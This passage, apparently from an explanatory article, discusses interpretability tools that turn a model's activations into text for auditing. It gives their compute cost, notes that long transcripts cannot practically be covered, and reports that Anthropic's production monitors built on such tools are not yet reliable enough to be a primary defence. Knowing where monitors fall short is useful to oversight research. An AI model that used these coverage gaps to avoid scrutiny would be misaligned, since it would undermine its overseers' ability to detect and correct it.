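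The compute required limits how widely auditors can apply the method. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and many real audits involve them.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
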